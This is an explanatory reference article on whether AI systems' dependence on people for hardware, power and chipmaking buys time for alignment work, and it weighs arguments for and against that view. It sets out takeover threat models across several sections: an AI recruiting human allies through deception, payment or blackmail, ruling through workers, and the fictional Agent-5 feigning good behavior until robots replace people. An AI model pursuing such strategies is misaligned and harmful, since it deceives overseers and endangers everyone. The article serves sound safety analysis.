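# AI's physical dependence on people as a window for safety work

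## What AI systems still need people for

AI systems run on physical equipment that people build, power, cool and repair. A large language model uses many chips in a data center, which needs electricity around the clock. The chips wear out, and new ones come from factories that depend on mines, ships and many specialists. Machines help with every part of this work, but hardly any of it would continue for long if the people left. Researchers who worry about advanced AI escaping human control disagree about whether this dependence gives people time to make the technology safe, and if so, how much.

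*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A *misaligned AI* pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. An *AI takeover* would mean AI systems gaining control over humanity's future that people cannot take back, whether or not anyone dies. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay on how such an event might kill people, treats the deaths as a separate question from the loss of control. *Human leverage* is people's ability to change what AI systems or their owners do by withholding work, power, parts or permission. *The window* is the period, now under way, in which AI systems cannot maintain and expand their hardware without human work.

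### From the server rack to the mine

The most immediate need is working chips. Most of the arithmetic in AI happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), and when large numbers of them run together, failures are constant. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that hardware caused 78% of the interruptions on a Meta training job with about 32,000 GPUs, with GPU memory the most common cause. At 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes. Software handles most of the immediate disruption by finding the faulty server, dropping it from the job and bringing in a spare.

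Many faults can be fixed without physical work. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 machines, three of them spares. Ten of the failures carried a GPU error code, and the standard remedy for all ten was a restart, a reset or a reboot. The share of failures that can be fixed this way varies a lot from site to site. *Leto* (2026), a paper on fast recovery, cites one set of jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a smaller study in which it fixed 73%.

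Other faults need a technician. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Automation does not shorten the wait for these repairs. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that automating fault detection and recovery for jobs on roughly 2,000 AI chips extended the longest uninterrupted run from 24 hours to 80, but repair times still depended on the outside servicing schedule.

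If nobody came to make repairs and all of IBM's failures were permanent, a cluster would lose half its machines in a little over a year at the higher failure rate and in just under three years at the lower one. A system that serves many copies of a model would shrink gradually, because each failed machine would take down only some of the copies. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, puts the working life of a GPU at about five to seven years even with care. The need for people to repair and replace hardware therefore gives them leverage that grows over months and years. Designing for robots does not obviously remove that leverage. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) makes robotic servicing the norm for data centers in space, but still lists repair facilities, warehouses and technical personnel among the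 needs of a large fleet.

Cooling can fail much faster. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) models a total loss of mains power at a site with dense, liquid-cooled servers. Temperatures passed the industry's limits within seconds without backup power for the pumps or a tank of stored cold water, but stayed within them when there was enough stored water. These defenses work automatically, so people are needed mainly for routine maintenance and when the automation fails to recover. In Sydney, for example, chillers have restarted into water so hot that they tripped again within minutes. Neglected liquid cooling also develops leaks and sensor faults, as Built In's *The Future of AI Depends on Solving This Problem* notes. Wild's models cover only the moments after a power cut, but a fair guess is that a cooling loop that otherwise runs normally would last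 weeks to months without maintenance.

In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) count human error as a contributing factor in nine out of ten data center outages, so a data center without people would avoid some mistakes. They also find that power remains the leading cause of serious outages, and the effects of having no people would show first in the power supply.

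The estimates here are old, and they come from half-serious articles about zombies, though the engineering in them is sober. Some time after the North American blackout of 2003, a power engineer writing as Una for the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope worked through what would happen to each type of plant:

| Type of plant | With nobody at the controls | With operators, but no new fuel |
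|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12–18 hours | 45–60 days, or six months and more at reduced output |
| Natural gas | 1–3 days, until pipelines lose pressure | Little or no gas on site at most plants |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more, until refueling |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential component fails |

The grid would go down before many of the plants, because each failure shifts load onto the rest. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. Coal then supplied about half of US electricity, but its share has since fallen sharply, so the exact timing is of little use today. Backup generators would not add much time, since an unattended diesel generator would last one or two days, according to National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013). Floods in Texas in 2025 caused a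 milder version of the problem, forcing data centers onto diesel while cutting off repair crews (Fortune, 2026).

The 24-hour figure, however, assumes that nobody answers the alarms, and answering them is largely screen work. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, about 80% of the staff of PJM, which manages transmission across 13 US states, worked from home, although a skeleton crew stayed in the control centers, according to Electricity Forum's *America's Electricity is Safe From the Coronavirus—for Now*. An AI system with access to the controls might do much of what those operators do. The right-hand column of the table would then be the better guide, and the main limits would be fuel and physical repair. For instance, refueling a nuclear plant takes hundreds of specialists every 18 to 24 months, according to *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall,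 Ozbek and colleagues, 2025). A small automated grid with solar panels and batteries could run even longer; National Geographic's estimate ranges from days to "possibly even years".

A halt in chip manufacture would affect AI systems more slowly. If every chip factory stopped tomorrow, running models would not stop as a result, but the amount of hardware in use would stop growing once the stock of new chips ran out, and would then shrink over the GPU lifetimes given above. The factories also need constant attention. ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, employs around 10,000 customer support staff to keep those machines running. Trumpf, which supplies high-performance lasers to ASML, has more than 500 service employees, who install the lasers and handle the 5% of repairs that ASML cannot do. Replacing a whole tool is slow even with everyone at work.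 TrendForce, a market research firm, cites lead times of 12 months for some common chipmaking tools and up to 24 months for certain imported power equipment.

Governments already use this dependence against each other, which gives some idea of how effective it is. US export rules barred employees of American and Dutch toolmakers from helping the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC install new tools or replace faulty components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. Bits&Chips reported that the Netherlands also planned to let licenses for servicing some ASML machines in China lapse. A later Tom's Hardware article noted that YMTC and other restricted Chinese chipmakers were still operating, but warned that plants are hard to maintain in the long run without American spare parts. Withholding service does its damage over years. These companies also still had skilled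 engineers of their own, and a factory with no people would presumably fail far sooner.

AI systems also depend on people's work across the economy outside the chip plant. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee lists mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber optic cable, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. Much of this work happens in scattered places, so a robot that does 99% of the job at a mine in Chile still needs somebody in Chile for the remaining 1%. An interruption in coal deliveries would affect a data center within about two months, while an interruption in the supply of quartz used to make silicon might not affect it for years.

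Nobody has carefully counted all these workers. The relevant number is the *minimum human workforce*, the smallest number of people needed to keep a given population of AI systems running. Cotra guessed that it is tens of millions for today's systems, and Lee agreed. Mulhall and colleagues estimate that 14 to 45 million workers keep the United States supplied with basic needs in an emergency, but that figure includes feeding and treating the population, so it neither confirms nor refutes the guess. The minimum could fall well before robots can do everything. Cotra and Lee consider *AI-directed labor*, physical work by people who follow an AI system's instructions, in their example through cameras and earpieces. These workers would need far less expertise than today's technicians.

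### Self-sufficient AI

AI systems that no longer needed people for anything on the list above would be self-sufficient. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 5, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them, that could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. The population must grow, not just survive, at first perhaps by fitting more copies onto the same hardware, and later by mining materials, making chips and building new power sources.

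Ability alone does not make an AI system self-sufficient either. A system might be able to run a power plant through robots in a world where people still run the power plants. If the people died, the robots would not be there, and the system might lose its electricity before it could build them. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on somebody having already installed the machines in enough places and handed over the work. Cotra, writing in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, counts this as a strength of the definition, since she expects companies to automate their own supply chains soon after AI systems become able to run them. Anyone who expects a long delay between ability and use disagrees with her about what will happen. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, a few people remain, and it is unclear whether those people could be replaced.

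Later in 2026, Cotra set out a finer scale in Planned Obsolescence. For any sector of the economy, the scale compares the output of people and machines together, machines alone, and people alone.

Machines reach *adequacy* when they can produce anything at all without people. Farming has not reached it. Cotra supposes that yields would fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines. Without people, they would fall by 100%, because the tractors would sit idle. These losses add up to far more than the whole harvest because people and machines make each other productive, so a large contribution from machines does not show that they can manage alone.

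*Parity* arrives when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people. At parity in AI research, a laboratory would lose more progress by switching off its AI systems than by sending all its researchers home, though people might still be much better at some parts of the job. When Cotra wrote, she thought that AI research was very close to adequacy but probably not there, and that AI agents left to themselves would likely get stuck within weeks. She was not certain, and noted that the arrival of adequacy would be hard to spot because no company would hand over its research to systems that could only just manage it.

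AI reaches *supremacy* in a field when removing the people would increase output. It has already done so in chess. A person paired with a chess program can draw against another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, but the person contributes nothing.

Self-sufficiency requires slightly more than adequacy in AI production, the sector that includes chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else that makes and runs AI. Machines working without people could make only a few chips a year and still count as adequate. But GPUs last five to seven years, so an AI population has to replace roughly 14–20% of its chips each year to avoid shrinking.

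AI research and AI production can pass these points years apart. Research happens mostly on computers, so an AI system that learns to do it can start at once, in as many copies as the available chips will run. Production needs robotic arms, motors and vehicles at particular sites, and somebody has to manufacture and install them. Cotra expects research to pass these points first. She thinks the systems produced by automated research would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, and that the main remaining task would be building enough machines for them to operate. AI systems could therefore outdo every human researcher for a period while still relying on people to keep the power on. Most of the interest in the window concerns this period.

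There are three main views of AI's physical dependence on people. One is that it gives people time to work on alignment and safeguards, because a misaligned AI that killed the people maintaining its hardware would also destroy itself. Another is that it offers false reassurance, because AI systems could gain lasting control by persuading, paying or coercing the people who still do the physical work. The third comes from Lee and others who have seen robots arrive later than expected, and who expect the dependence to last for decades.

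## The case that physical dependence buys time

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI system to everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts responded with an essay concluding that "murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI [transformative AI]." It argued that both sides in a conflict can lose, and that an AI that killed the people who run the power plants, repair depots and chip factories would destroy what it runs on.

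Without people, the AI would lose knowledge as well as power and spare parts. Engineers learn much of chipmaking through apprenticeship and carry it in their heads, and AI Impacts notes that other organizations have found this knowledge difficult to copy. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects AI systems to have less trouble, because companies can profit by training them on this knowledge and very capable systems might fill the gaps by trial and error.

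A sufficiently capable AI might be able to work everything out alone, but it could not be sure without trying. AI Impacts argues that an AI with plans for the distant future would take an unacceptable risk by staking them on untested skills. Better robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have capable hands and still find a skilled trade hard to learn.

The AI could practice first. The essay's most useful point is probably its reply that people could see the practice. Finding out whether a very intelligent system is lying about its aims may be extremely hard, but finding out whether it is making chips or running its own electric grid is much easier. That advantage lasts only as long as such work looks suspicious. If companies automate their supply chains as quickly as Cotra expects, a misaligned AI could learn to do this work with its owners' approval, as part of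 an ordinary commercial project.

A commenter on the essay objected that an AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many more. The commenter also thought AI Impacts had missed partial fixes because it hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. These complaints are fair. The essay doesn't estimate how long the dependence will last, and an AI that planned ahead would have the chips, solar panels and spare parts that people left behind. Under Cotra's definition, AI systems that could run on this stock until they had built their own factories would already count as self-sufficient, even if no robot had ever run a chip factory, so self-sufficiency could come before full automation.

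### What a takeover would have to include

If killing everybody too early is self-defeating, an AI that wants to survive must first gain control of whatever will maintain and expand its hardware. That could be people, robots, or something more exotic, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves. An AI might rule through human workers without killing anyone, but *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* says that if an AI wants a world without humans, "it needs independent robotic infrastructure".

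If an AI had to build its own industrial base before it could do without people, a takeover would be slower and easier to see than a surprise plague. Even a modest base would need a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and robots able to work in all three. The point of no return would probably come during this build-up, well before anybody died.

The argument also suggests a policy. People can count robots, so governments could impose a *robot cap*, a legal limit on how many robots may exist or be made, or on how fast the number may grow. With fewer or less capable robots, an AI would need more people and would have to keep them alive and working. Even without a cap, a sudden surge in production would be difficult at present. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in April 2026 that the supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, limits the world to about 500,000 humanoid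 robots a year, roughly 30 times current output. At that rate a million robots would take two years, and Cotra thinks an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, human or robotic. Epoch expects the production limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

A cap on robots would not stop self-copying microscopic machines, so the same reasoning also favors pausing AI development before AI systems can design them. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that AI systems could become self-sufficient by using such machines. In her version, however, AI systems in a data center would start by directing people and robots in laboratory experiments, so even this route might depend on people at first.

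Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, reached a similar requirement by studying whether an AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how a team of three considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change as possible means. They concluded that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support.

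To kill everyone, an AI would need to keep running without human support, because a single attack would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to reach isolated communities while the economy that supplied it was collapsing. Even an AI with no wish to survive would need working hardware until everyone was dead, so the argument applies to it too. The argument offers limited comfort, because an AI that failed partway could still have killed nearly everyone.

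### The premises

The full argument has six premises, of which four are empirical and two concern the AI's motives:

1. AI systems would eventually stop running without human work. (Empirical)
2. Replacing that work with machines will take years. (Empirical)
3. People would notice an AI setting out to replace them, and could still stop it. (Empirical)
4. An AI that might attempt a takeover has long-term goals, so it wants to keep running. (Motive)
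5. Such an AI would rather wait than gamble on skills it has never tested. (Motive)
6. While the AI needs people, it cannot obtain their work against their wishes. (Empirical)

If all six hold, an AI that turned on people before it was self-sufficient would defeat its own purposes, and people have until then to make AI safe.

Few dispute that today's AI systems would eventually stop working without people, but forecasts of how long it will take to replace human work range from a few years to many decades.

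The premise that AI systems will have long-term goals is less secure, and AI Impacts does not claim to know that it is true, only to show what follows if it is. People usually fear that an AI would kill them because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer opponents, an idea known as instrumental convergence. But such goals also give an AI a reason to survive. An AI without them would have less reason to avoid its own destruction, and also less reason to seize the world. This argument covers the standard case of a power-seeking AI, but not every AI that might kill people. AI Impacts points out that some people commit murder-suicide, and an AI might do the equivalent. An AI might also have a goal that human deaths would satisfy at once, and so not care what happened to its hardware afterwards.

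Waiting is not always safer for an AI, either. An AI that expected its developers to retrain it or shut it down next month would be choosing between a risky future after an attack and almost no future. Good oversight could conceivably prompt a desperate early attempt, though such an attempt is also more likely to fail.

*You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* goes further and suggests that replacing people might never make economic sense for an AI, because people repair and reproduce themselves and are made of some of the most abundant materials in the universe. This would give an AI a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to leave them in charge.

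That makes the last premise, about obtaining work against people's wishes, the most important one. Without it, the others show only that a sensible AI would not kill everyone too soon, not that it could not take over. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need cooperation from all the relevant workers around the world, which is much harder to get than persuading a small group of its own choosing. This reply is reasonable while there are tens of millions of such workers. Even so, Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

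### Time, without permanent protection

The claim is therefore only that physical dependence gives people time before a misaligned AI can do without them. The dependence does not make the AI aligned, and it will probably end one day. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, argued in reply to RAND that once people have lost control they will probably not regain it, so an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. An AI that ruled through human workers could keep them on until its robots were ready.

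Cotra's use of self-sufficiency fits this limited claim. In Planned Obsolescence she proposed forecasting it, partly because it is directly connected to extinction. She did not offer it as a deadline for safety work, and she warned against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before adopting alignment and control measures.

She told Lee that self-sufficiency is "a pretty late milestone" and that weaker milestones would probably matter more for policy. Her main example is the minimum human workforce that AI systems would need. She argues that it matters a great deal whether they need a million people or a thousand, because if they need only thousands or hundreds, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

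### When a delay would help

A simple model, which is this reference's own, shows when postponing self-sufficiency would make people safer. It uses three dates:

- S is when AI systems become self-sufficient.
- C is when AI systems could obtain the human work they need whatever people want, supposing that they still need about as many people as today.
- A is when alignment is good enough.

The window is long enough only if A comes before both S and C (A < min(S, C)). The dates below are illustrations, not forecasts.

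| | S | C | A | S after a delay | Outcome after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2036 | 2030 | 2033 | 2040 | Alignment still comes too late |
| Case 2 | 2036 | 2042 | 2038 | 2039 | Alignment comes in time |

In the first case, AI systems can command the human labor they need in 2030, three years before alignment is good enough. Delaying AI self-sufficiency from 2036 to 2040 gains nothing, because a misaligned AI could already command the workers it needs. To have alignment ready in time, people would have to make that labor harder for AI to command or solve alignment more than three years sooner.

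In the second case, people could withhold their work until 2042, but machines make that work unnecessary in 2036, two years before alignment is good enough. A three-year delay would close that gap, but a one-year delay would be too short.

Nobody knows the real dates, so in practice the value of a delay is the probability that it makes the difference. A delay of *d* years does so only if alignment is ready (A) on or after the date AI becomes self-sufficient (S), but before both S + *d* and the date AI systems can command human labor (C). Somebody who is almost sure that C will come before A should put little value on slower progress in robotics, however soon they expect self-sufficiency.

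The dates also affect one another. As machines take over more tasks, the minimum human workforce shrinks, and an AI that could never have commanded tens of millions of people might manage a few thousand. It could then get the labor it needed before C. So how people bring about a delay matters as much as its length. Suppose that in the second case machines did nearly everything by 2035, and a law kept the last few thousand jobs for people until 2039. Self-sufficiency would arrive three years later, as intended, but an AI would have to win over only those few thousand workers, and might do so before 2038. A limit that kept millions of people necessary throughout would protect much better.

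AI companies plan to use AI systems in their safety research, so a slowdown in AI research generally might also postpone good alignment along with self-sufficiency. Slowing only robots and factories would mostly avoid this.

### What the time is for

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that produces a podcast about AI, Cotra described how she would use a period of warning. This period is shorter than the window of physical dependence, and would last perhaps 6 to 18 months, from the automation of AI research to the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. If AI systems take over research before production, as she expects, they will still need people during those months.

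Her plan is to shift as much AI labor as possible from building better AI to protection. Some of that labor would go into alignment research, with each generation of AI systems helping to align and control the next. Other AI systems would find and patch software flaws in power grids and weapons before attackers could exploit them, or speed up the detection of new diseases and the manufacture of medicines and protective equipment. Defenses against disease would be especially valuable because they would help against an AI that did not care about its own survival. Physical dependence may not deter such an AI.

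The plan works only if people notice the period coming and it lasts at least six months or a year. Cotra says it would fail if AI went from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, or if the first systems able to improve AI were bad at everything else. The systems doing the protective work might also be misaligned, which would give them as much reason to do poor work on disease as on alignment research. Checking everything they produced would slow the work, but trusting them too early could give them the power to take over.

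People can also use the time to monitor machinery and the behavior of AI systems. Cotra argued in January 2026 that a model trying to take over that summer would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* proposes a warning sign, a fully automated data center that can keep operating without a working global supply chain.

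Institutions also need time. Cotra wants AI companies to publish evidence about how much AI is speeding up their own research, so that outside experts can examine it and raise an alarm that the public will believe. She also hopes AI tools will help people find policies that opposing groups can accept. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would allow far longer for this work. He discusses his proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). It depends on the United States and China agreeing to slow AI development. The two countries would then spend a cautious decade solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping decisions reversible.

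People could also use the time to make the window last longer. Keeping skilled workers in power plants, chip factories and repair crews would preserve the human leverage the argument relies on. But commercial pressure favors automating these jobs. Cotra says demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, and she expects the shortage to give companies a strong reason to automate chip production.

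## The case that physical dependence is false reassurance

Critics of this argument mostly accept that AI systems need people, but deny that this need would keep people in charge, or even alive. Some think an AI could command the workers it depends on, or run on existing supplies while it built replacements for them. Others expect people to give up control without being attacked. All of these objections count against the claim that people are safe while AI needs them, but only some count against the weaker claim that this need gives people time to work on safety.

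### Influence without a body

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considers how AI systems could be dangerous without bodies. He asks readers to imagine highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as humanity and multiplying fast, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about them should also worry about a similar population of AIs.

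The AI population could be large from the start. Karnofsky supposes that training the first AI able to do any remote job takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. The developer could instead run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 6% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money and recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once AIs were in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy property. Because they would legally own the property, the authorities might not notice that an AI was using it as a headquarters.

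Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar answer in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect an AI to start by paying, persuading or blackmailing individuals. It could gain more leverage by breaking into the systems that run critical infrastructure, and later acquire its own machinery and robots. To show that an AI can raise money, they cite Truth_Terminal, a language model with an account on X. It asked its audience for funds to hire a server, and by September 2025 it held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

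An AI doesn't need a body to start causing trouble. But the comparison with people on another planet leaves out the dependence in dispute, because those people would have their own farms and power stations, and nobody on Earth could switch them off. Karnofsky concedes that people could make things harder for the AIs by unplugging servers, though he takes little comfort from it. A hidden headquarters would help an AI survive a shutdown order, but its servers would still need electricity, spare parts and technicians from the outside economy.

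### Ruling through people

An AI that can recruit a few helpers might come to command everybody it needs. Cotra and Lee discussed an extreme version, in which a thousand people wear head cameras and follow an AI's directions through earpieces while doing unskilled physical work. Cotra asked whether such AI-directed labor could come many years before AI became fully self-sufficient, and Lee agreed that it could. If people were willing, he said, an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. But he thought this would take tens of millions of people, and he hoped they wouldn't put up with it.

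Lee also argued against the smaller number. If an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Cotra said she meant millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining odd jobs. Lee doubted that too, because the odd jobs are spread across the world. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire somebody for the rest, and then expand the whole system. The minimum human workforce might then not shrink at all. If each unit of output needed 99% less human work but output grew a hundredfold, AI systems would need as many people as before.

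An AI that needed only a few thousand helpers could search the world for people who were desperate, greedy or sympathetic to its aims. It might gather them in a few places and watch them closely, and a conspiracy might be enough to supply them. If it needed tens of millions, it could not be so selective. It would need people who were already near the right mines and power lines, or could move there, and many of them would object, talk to each other or leave. They would also need food, medicine and care for their children. To supply this workforce, the AI would have to keep much of ordinary society going, which only something like a government could do.

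An AI that needs human workers might still come to control them by taking over a government or a company. Dictators depend on millions of workers who did not choose them and often cannot remove them. Most employees of large companies have never met the owners, and would keep turning up for work if an AI quietly took the owners' place. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, describes an AI winning over officials with excellent advice, traded favors and ordinary lobbying. The AI in the story is far better at politics than any person, but according to a note in the scenario, the plot would still make sense if the AI were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist.

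The best reply is that dependence would limit how badly such a ruler could treat people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their police and armies, that these people can refuse orders, and that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An AI that ruled through tens of millions of workers would have to feed them and would be vulnerable to a general strike. That is a real constraint, but it protects people's lives better than their control over the future. The AI could also weaken it by automating surveillance and armed force first. Workers in the mines and chip plants would then still be necessary but would find it much harder to refuse to work.

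### Seizing control first and building later

The AI could instead act before it has an industrial base. It would need only to be confident that it could keep running in the meantime and secure factories afterwards. It would inherit the world's chips, solar panels and spare parts. If most homes and businesses stopped using electricity, it could divert the remaining power to its data centers.

How long the chips would last depends on how many the AI needs. At the failure rates given earlier for IBM's clusters, an AI that needed half of today's chips could run for one to three years without repairs, and one that needed only 1% could run for about 7.5 to 19 years. Chips also wear out with age, so these figures may be too high, but spares that stayed switched off should last longer. For an AI that needed so little hardware, electricity would probably be a more pressing problem than chip failures.

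An online debate about this scenario reached a similar conclusion. One participant imagined that everybody had died, leaving a brilliant AI on one chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots would scavenge more chips and panels, repair each other and, in time, build a chip industry much simpler than today's, which companies have designed to be cheap rather than easy to rebuild. The other participant had argued that the power would fail within weeks, but after learning that the solar panel was not connected to the grid, agreed that the AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

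The two had mainly assumed different amounts of hardware. An AI that needs a large data center stops running if the grid fails, while an AI that fits on one chip might keep running. If AI systems become efficient enough, they could therefore become self-sufficient earlier than a survey of robots and factories would suggest.

The main objection is that a conflict would break the supply chains the AI needs. An attack strong enough to stop people from switching the AI off would probably also stop them from making parts. Factories depend on suppliers in many countries, so an AI that captured a chip plant intact would soon run short of chemicals and components. It could not fix the shortage by threatening the plant's staff, because the missing supplies would be elsewhere.

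This objection is convincing against a violent takeover by an AI that needs a lot of hardware, but weaker if nobody fights. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines an AI headquarters with enough weapons and allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Trade could continue during the standoff. Governments could refuse to sell to the headquarters, but judging by the restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, withholding parts and service takes years to do serious damage and works only if the other suppliers cooperate.

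### Robots that people build willingly

An AI might not need to force people to build the workforce that would replace them, because they expect to profit from building it. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain has a misaligned AI, Agent-5, that could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027. Agent-5 holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug", and works through the existing political system instead. Deploying the AI everywhere is easy because, according to the scenario's summary, this is "what the humans wanted to do anyways".

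In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, open special economic zones where ordinary regulations do not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI arrive seeking very high pay. The AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of how to build each factory. Lee hoped people would refuse a similar arrangement, but here they are well paid and glad of the work. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. This is an *industrial explosion*, very fast growth in physical production once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. In 2030, when the robots no longer need help, a successor to the AI kills almost everyone.

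The order of events matters more than the dates. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control. Robot production reached a million a month a year later, and the killing came about a year and a half after that. So people lost control while the AI still needed them, and that need didn't help them regain control.

The story also shows how dependence could make people complacent. The AI has a reason to behave well while it relies on human workers, and people trust it more each week that nothing goes wrong. They ridicule the researchers who predicted disaster. An observer who forgot about the dependence could easily mistake the AI's patience for alignment, so it is important to know whether good behavior now predicts good behavior later.

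One reply is that a build-up on this scale could not happen so fast. A million robots a month is 24 times the rate that Epoch AI thought gearbox supply would allow in 2026. Epoch points out that even if robots' abilities improved overnight, workers would still have to build each machine from physical components in factories. AI 2027 answers that countries converted whole industries during the Second World War, and that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison with cars makes rapid growth plausible once suitable factories exist, but it doesn't show that a new industry could reach that point in a year.

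People would also see it happening. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for sometimes assuming that society will sleepwalk into superintelligence. Job losses, autonomous weapons and data center construction could alarm the public long before then and lead governments to act. That is possible, but alarm is not enough. In the AI 2027 scenario, a fifth of Americans already name AI as the country's most important problem when a committee votes 6–4 to keep using a suspect model.

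This argument is compatible with the view that dependence gives people time. Agent-5 waits because it depends on people, who then use that time to make themselves unnecessary. That is more a failure of policy than a flaw in the reasoning about physical dependence. A cap on robots would address it directly if governments adopted one before the AI had much influence over them.

### Biological and molecular machines

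Tiny machines that copy themselves could make robots unnecessary, and Cotra told Lee that self-sufficient AI might arrive this way first. Yudkowsky and Soares include microscopic self-copying factories in their story of a takeover. Kraus explains that they expect a superintelligent AI to need few experiments, because it would learn more from simulations and existing data and would use its first results to build faster laboratories. Kraus replies that the invention might still be difficult, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than people. Lee points out that engineers have built airplanes that outdo birds in some ways but are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch, and he thinks technology resembling living tissue could take decades. No evidence settles the matter. Since the early experiments would probably need human help, these machines look more likely to shorten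 the window than to eliminate it.

### Losing control without an attack

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because those institutions cannot function without human work. About 60% of US national income goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments educate people and grant them rights partly because they need skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

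Countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, show what can happen when this need is weaker. Their governments rely less on taxing citizens, so they can ignore many of them and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that live on the profits of AI to face similar incentives.

This could happen even if no company or country wanted it. Companies that replaced people with cheaper and faster AI would outcompete those that did not, and military rivalry would put the same pressure on governments. Attempts to fix one part of the problem could make another worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on the state far more than it depended on them.

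Much of this could happen while AI systems still needed people for physical work. AI can take over management, legal work and administration before robots can repair fiber optic cables in crawl spaces. The people who did the remaining physical work would keep some bargaining power, perhaps a lot at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. If the model is right, human leverage could also fade well before the window closed, while some people were still needed.

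*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes the most detailed reply. It argues that if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies, land and machines, so the income would go to them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. The likely result would be extreme concentration of power among a few people, rather than everyone losing power. It also questions how a few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies could lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them. It estimates that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite technical alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A slow process would also give people time to understand the problem and respond.

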